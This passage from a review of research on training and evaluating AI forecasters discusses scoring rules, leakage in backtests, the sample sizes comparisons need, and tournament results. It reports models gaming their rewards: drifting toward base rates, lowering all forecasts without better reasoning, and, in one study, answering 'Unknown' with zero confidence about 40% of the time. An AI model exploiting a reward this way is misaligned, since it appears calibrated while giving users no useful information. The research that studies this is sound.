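Every model beat the base rate, so none had simply learned to repeat it. Training with the Brier score more than doubled the margin over the base rate, improving on the untrained model by 0.021 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.031). Training with Beta(8,8) improved on the untrained model by 0.013 (interval 0.001 to 0.026).

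Recalibration again looks like a strong alternative to training. The untrained model's expected calibration error of 0.110 implies that miscalibration worsens its Brier score by at least about 0.012. Removing that error would raise the model's margin over the base rate from 0.018 to about 0.030, almost as much as training with Beta(8,8) achieved.

The researchers also used the model of bias, information and noise to estimate how much each of the three contributed to each trained version's improvement. The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the trained version got worse in that respect.

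| Reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information | Information as a share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 13% |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 37% |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 27% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 21% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 | 63% |

Lower bias was the largest part of every improvement, although added information contributed almost as much for the version trained with Beta(8,8). That version gained about as much information as the Brier-trained one but scored worse, because its bias fell less and its forecasts became noisier. The added information improved the Brier-trained version's Brier score by only about 0.007.

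After training, the models gave low probabilities much more often. That suits a set of questions where 71.5% resolve as no, and a model could learn to do it without reading the articles any better. Lowering every forecast equally would not help a model rank events, and ranking improved only modestly. In pairs of one event that occurred and one that didn't, the untrained model gave the event that occurred the higher probability 72.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% to 75.1% for the trained versions. Even the gain in information may partly reflect learning which categories of question tend to resolve as no.

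The ranking of the five rules is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run. When the researchers trained three versions with the logarithmic score and three with the Brier score, the logarithmic versions had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained versions differed by up to 0.005, more than the gap between the best and fourth-best rules in the main comparison. As in that comparison, the Brier-trained versions had more information, while the logarithmic versions had less bias and noise. The two groups ranked events equally well on average, perhaps because the Brier-trained versions' extra noise cancelled their extra information.

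The Beta(8,8) version also wrote about seven times as much as the spherical version, averaging 2,692 tokens (word fragments) per answer, so the comparison did not hold computing effort constant. The researchers used the same training settings for every rule instead of tuning them for each. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training. They had an obvious interest in showing that training works, but less reason to favor a particular rule.

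### Better evidence or better habits?

Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that training with rewards based only on outcomes may encourage some models to forecast base rates. They recommend comparing this training with a simple correction to the untrained model's forecasts, since researchers may otherwise credit training with gains that the correction could produce with much less effort.

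Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports scores on Metaculus's scale, where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always giving the previous tournament's base rate of 18.8% scores 22.3. With research supplied by Mantic's system, GPT-OSS-120B scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 after it. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points, and the trained model never reached the untrained model's 38.6, so the research and tools improved scores on these questions more than training did.

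Ye and colleagues separated the two more directly. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, another open-weight model, to search for news and forecast the same events at several dates. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models found, then had several models forecast from each set without searching further. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for all possible answers, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions elsewhere.

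| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained model | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The articles that the trained model found improved the scores of all four forecasters in the experiment, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.011 to 0.016. So training taught the model to find better evidence. But when both models read the same articles, the trained model's advantage was about 0.06, several times as large. More than half of that advantage, 0.035, remained without any articles.

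A forecaster who gives every possible answer the same probability scores 0.771 on these questions. Without articles, the untrained model did worse than this and the trained model did about the same. Much of what the model learned in training was therefore to stop being confident when it knew nothing. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't help anyone predict a particular event. The rest of the trained model's advantage suggests that it also made better use of the articles it read.

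A model can have good calibration and a high rank but still score poorly. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, letting it search for evidence but hiding the market price. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions, its Brier score of 0.254 was better than those of four leading commercial models, but always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten all five. When the models could see the market price, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the price.

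The trained model also searched less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, but it could also mean that the model had learned to rely on general expectations. In one example, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The trained model found only old material, reasoned as if the 2024 election had not yet happened, and forecast 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast earned a good Brier score of 0.04. A reward based only on the outcome would be the same for a well-researched forecast of 20%.

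### Calibrated answers that avoid the question

Open-ended questions give a model another way to be calibrated without forecasting. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model names an answer and gives the probability q that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if the answer is wrong.

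If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model honestly reports c, its expected score is c². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of only 0.01, while answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence always scores zero. A model trained with this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Those answers are calibrated, because "Unknown" is never right, but they give the user no information.

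Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding a point for each correct answer. The 10% guess then scores 0.11 on average, and the model still does best by reporting its probability honestly, because the extra point doesn't depend on q. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that it scored below the zero it would have got by always giving 0% confidence.

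Training questions can also contain their own answers, as more than 40% of the selected drafts did. Training a model without removing these answers made its forecasts worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

### Replacing the outcome with a smoother target

Because single outcomes are noisy rewards, some researchers use a different target. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats the market price as the true probability, which in effect trains a model to predict the price. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to predict the winners of American football games in progress. Rewarding the model according to who won each game failed, partly because it corrupted the model's written reasoning, so they instead rewarded it for matching how often past teams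 had won from similar positions.

The resulting model was as well calibrated as the betting market. But its target was a base rate for a narrow group of situations, and a simple estimate from a table had the same Brier score. The market was slightly more accurate, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game that neither the model nor the table had.

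## What an AI forecasting record can show

Researchers tested most of these trained models on events that had already happened. In such a backtest, a system forecasts as if from an earlier date, and researchers can score it immediately instead of waiting months. But a system that has been exposed to the outcome can score well without forecasting, a problem called leakage.

### How outcomes leak into a backtest

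The outcome may already be in a model's training data. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, and researchers often use only questions that resolved later, but these dates are approximate, so the model's release date is a safer limit. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that there was no record of a meeting. When told its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that the date may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

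A system that searches the web can also find the outcome there. Search engines can limit results to pages from before a given date, but a page's stated date may be wrong, and its owner may have updated it since. One search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Search engines also rank old pages by what has become important since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently in the results, though it became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Discarding pages that contain later news doesn't fully solve the problem, because the original version of a discarded page may have been misleading, and without it the system may avoid a mistake it would have made at the time.

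Finally, the question can give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster who knew that the question had been settled by 2025 could answer no without knowing anything about her health, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one set of questions from forecasting platforms, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% had resolved early and so needed no forecasting. In another set, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved.

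Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can be worse, because reporters mostly write about things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

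### How much leakage improves a score

Even a faint memory of an outcome can substantially improve a model's Brier score. Suppose that without any memory of the outcome, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that occurred, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a drop three quarters as large as perfect memory would produce. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a share w(2 − w) of its Brier score, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

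One experiment measured the effect of leaked outcomes by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for the first copy and omitted them for the second. A single document about a question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. On questions without planted documents, the first copy had no advantage. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, so leakage helps most on the questions where a skilled forecaster would otherwise stand out.

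Researchers commonly check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, then compared the earlier questions with the later ones. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061, although none could have memorized the outcomes. A model's training data is more informative about events shortly after the cutoff than about events a year later. The same effect may explain part of the drop in performance that Douven found on questions that resolved after the models' training.

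Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from this legitimate advantage, however many questions there are. Researchers need another comparison, such as ForecastBench's archive of forecasts made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over the archived forecasts of older OpenAI models was 0.078 greater just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), which suggests leakage. Researchers can't simply subtract 0.078 from GPT-5.5's score, because the same kind of estimate was about twice the true average effect in the experiment with planted leaks. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in several other leading models, but the smallest effects their tests could reliably detect were roughly 0.05 to 0.11, far larger than most differences between good forecasters.

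### Six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions, sampled from more than 600,000 that had resolved on Polymarket. The models received only the text of each question, with no news, search or market price. Half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and the rest on or after 30 June 2025. The last column compares each model's score on the later questions with the score of a forecaster who always gave the later period's base rate.

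| Model | Training data ended | Brier score, earlier questions | Brier score, later questions | Margin over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
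| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 | −0.018 |

If the Claude models had memorized many outcomes, they would probably have done better on the earlier questions, but all four did worse. This doesn't rule out leakage, because the later questions seem to have been easier. The Qwen models' scores also improved on the later questions, by 0.021 and 0.030, although their training data ended much earlier.

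Li and colleagues published a Murphy decomposition only for Claude Opus. From the earlier to the later questions, its calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.012, its resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, and the uncertainty of the events fell from 0.233 to 0.215. Opus was better calibrated on the later questions but less able to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not. Losing access to remembered outcomes or a change in the questions could have caused this.

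The later questions are not a clean test for every model, because about 42% of those that Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before its training data ended. Opus 4.1 did not have this advantage and still had the best score, so the small margin over the base rate seems to be real.

A base rate for the whole period is an easy reference to beat, however. Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather questions and 0.205 on sports questions, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the events in each category occurred. If 14% of the weather events occurred, a forecaster who always said 14% would have scored 0.12 and beaten the model. Some of the model's margin over the base rate may therefore come from telling categories apart, as in Hamill and Juras's example of two islands. Some categories are also too small to support conclusions. Opus 4.1's two best scores, 0.101 and 0.102, were on only 14 finance questions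 and 34 geopolitical ones.

### How many questions a comparison needs

To compare two forecasters, one can take the difference between their Brier scores on each question and average it. Let s be the standard deviation of these differences and d the true average difference. With independent questions, the number needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result is about

n = (2.8 × s / d)².

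The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. If s is 0.15 and d is 0.01, n is about 1,760. The confidence intervals in the Polymarket study imply values of s between 0.13 and 0.21 for pairs of models, so 0.15 is realistic. The next table shows what tests of different sizes can detect when s is 0.15.

| Independent questions | Difference in Brier score with an 80% chance of detection |
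|---|---|
| 50 | 0.059 |
| 99 | 0.042 |
| 500 | 0.019 |
| 1,760 | 0.010 |
| 7,060 | 0.005 |

Metaculus compared its bots and professionals on 99 questions in spring 2026. That is probably too few questions to detect a real advantage of 0.02 for the professionals, which would be comparable to the margins over the base rate in the Polymarket study.

Real questions are rarely independent. If they come in groups of ten about the same war or election, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. Detecting a difference of 0.01 then takes about 4,900 questions.

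In an extreme case, 100 questions may contain no more information than one. Suppose 100 policies will all go ahead if one party wins an election and all be dropped if the other wins, and each party has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% for every policy and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first party will win scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is twice as bad, but the gambler has a perfect record half the time. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters from several different starting dates, so that a single election can't determine the whole ranking.

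Checking calibration on rare events takes more questions still. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 1% chance and 2% of them occur. To have an 80% chance of detecting this error, we need about 1,000 questions with a 1% forecast. If only a tenth of the forecaster's predictions are 1%, the full record must contain about 10,000 questions. By comparison, about 190 questions are enough to detect that events given a 50% chance occur 60% of the time. The Brier score helps little, because giving a 2% event a 1% chance worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. An insurer that made the same error would collect half the premiums needed to cover its claims.

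With so few events, the less informative forecaster can also look better calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks miscalibrated because one of the five favourites wins, which is 20% rather than 10%, but has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

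### Tournament wins and trading profits

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems took second and fifth place. Hindustan Times reported that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The winning system beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

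Among hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled. Suppose 500 equally skilled people answer 50 independent questions, and the difference between any two people's Brier scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The luckiest person would beat the average score by about 0.046, more than any Claude model's margin over the base rate in the Polymarket study. When Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested on ForecastBench, none beat the market price. A list of winners doesn't allow that correction, and entrants who want to finish first also have reason to exaggerate their forecasts.

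The order near the top can change quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) includes a leaderboard with AI systems in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, considers such placings closer to exhibition results than to a strict test against humans. The Cup also rewards persistence, because forecasters earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

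The results are still some evidence of skill. If AI systems were a tenth of the entrants and no better than the rest, they would take three or more of the top five places less than 1% of the time. Repeated success is stronger evidence. Systems from Mantic and Cassi were both in the Cup's top five on 20 August, and Metaculus had ranked them fourth and sixth among 173 bots in its spring FutureEval tournament. An average bot would have about a 3% chance of finishing in the top six there, so two good placings on different questions are hard to dismiss as luck. Liang's bot was also leading a separate competition for AI systems when it won the Cup.

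Trading profits raise the same selection problem. The Preseen developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million made the sixth-best return in the history of Kalshi. Someone making only fair bets has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money that much, because fair bets break even on average. If a million people tried, at most about 18 would be expected to succeed by luck. But if only 50 developers of forecasting systems tried, the chance that any would succeed by luck is at most about 0.1%. How impressive the profit is therefore depends on how many people one thinks it was selected from, and the small number of such developers is a reason to take it seriously.

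FutureSearch's gain of 6% on $100,000 is less remarkable. If it came from 100 independent bets of $1,000 at even odds, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 10%. A full list of bets, including those made by developers who lost money, would be much more informative than the percentage.

Unlike good calibration, a profit is at least evidence that a forecaster knows which prices are wrong. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sports. All the models were better calibrated than the market, but making money against it was still difficult.

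### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Most of this evidence comes from questions about whether something will happen within a few months, but decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they adopt a particular policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. By November 2026, researchers there expected that the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and were working on a new benchmark with results due in a few months. The tournament results that Wilson published on 1 December don't measure conditional forecasting separately, so they don't show whether the researchers were right.

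Checking conditional forecasts takes more questions because nobody can score a forecast unless its condition comes true. If that happens one time in ten, detecting a difference of 0.01 requires about 17,600 questions instead of 1,760.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. Suppose the economy is bad before half of all elections. The opposition wins 80% of elections when the economy is bad and 40% when it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of staying bad the next year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The economy is therefore bad a year after 53% of opposition victories and 33% of defeats. A forecaster who gives those two numbers is calibrated, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

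A forecaster could correct for this by giving separate forecasts for good and bad economies, and AI systems could do the same with many more variables than people have time to consider. Nobody has yet shown how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing it with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay from there many times. This lets them measure the decision's true effect, which is impossible with historical events. The real world is harder to predict than a game, so the most useful result may be how much worse AI systems do on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

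Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. The Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Backtesting over decades would need a model that had learned nothing about those decades. Zhang and Stadie point out that such a model would be too outdated to represent a current one.

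Success on ordinary questions may even be a misleading guide to how well a model forecasts some long-range risks. In May 2026, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and UC Berkeley reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course. They found this in simulated epidemics and in real data on Covid-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. The more capable models extended the growth too aggressively, so the upper end of their forecast ranges was too high.

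Yes-or-no questions can hide this error. Suppose an epidemic will probably peak at 20,000 cases, and two models both assign a high probability to its passing 1,000. They will receive nearly the same Brier score on that question, even if one gives a 5% chance of more than 50,000 cases and the other a 5% chance of more than a million. A hospital planning for the worst case would prepare very differently depending on which forecast it used. In the study, the more capable models scored better when the researchers judged the same forecasts at a single threshold, but worse when the score included the upper end of the range. The researchers recommend using both kinds of score.

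Good forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One such miss proves little, but forecasters had made similar ones repeatedly since 2022. Some experts see these misses as a single correlated error and expect future forecasts to do better. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates, which works well on most subjects, fails for AI. We can't yet tell which explanation is right, because the misses all come from the same few years of unexpectedly fast progress.
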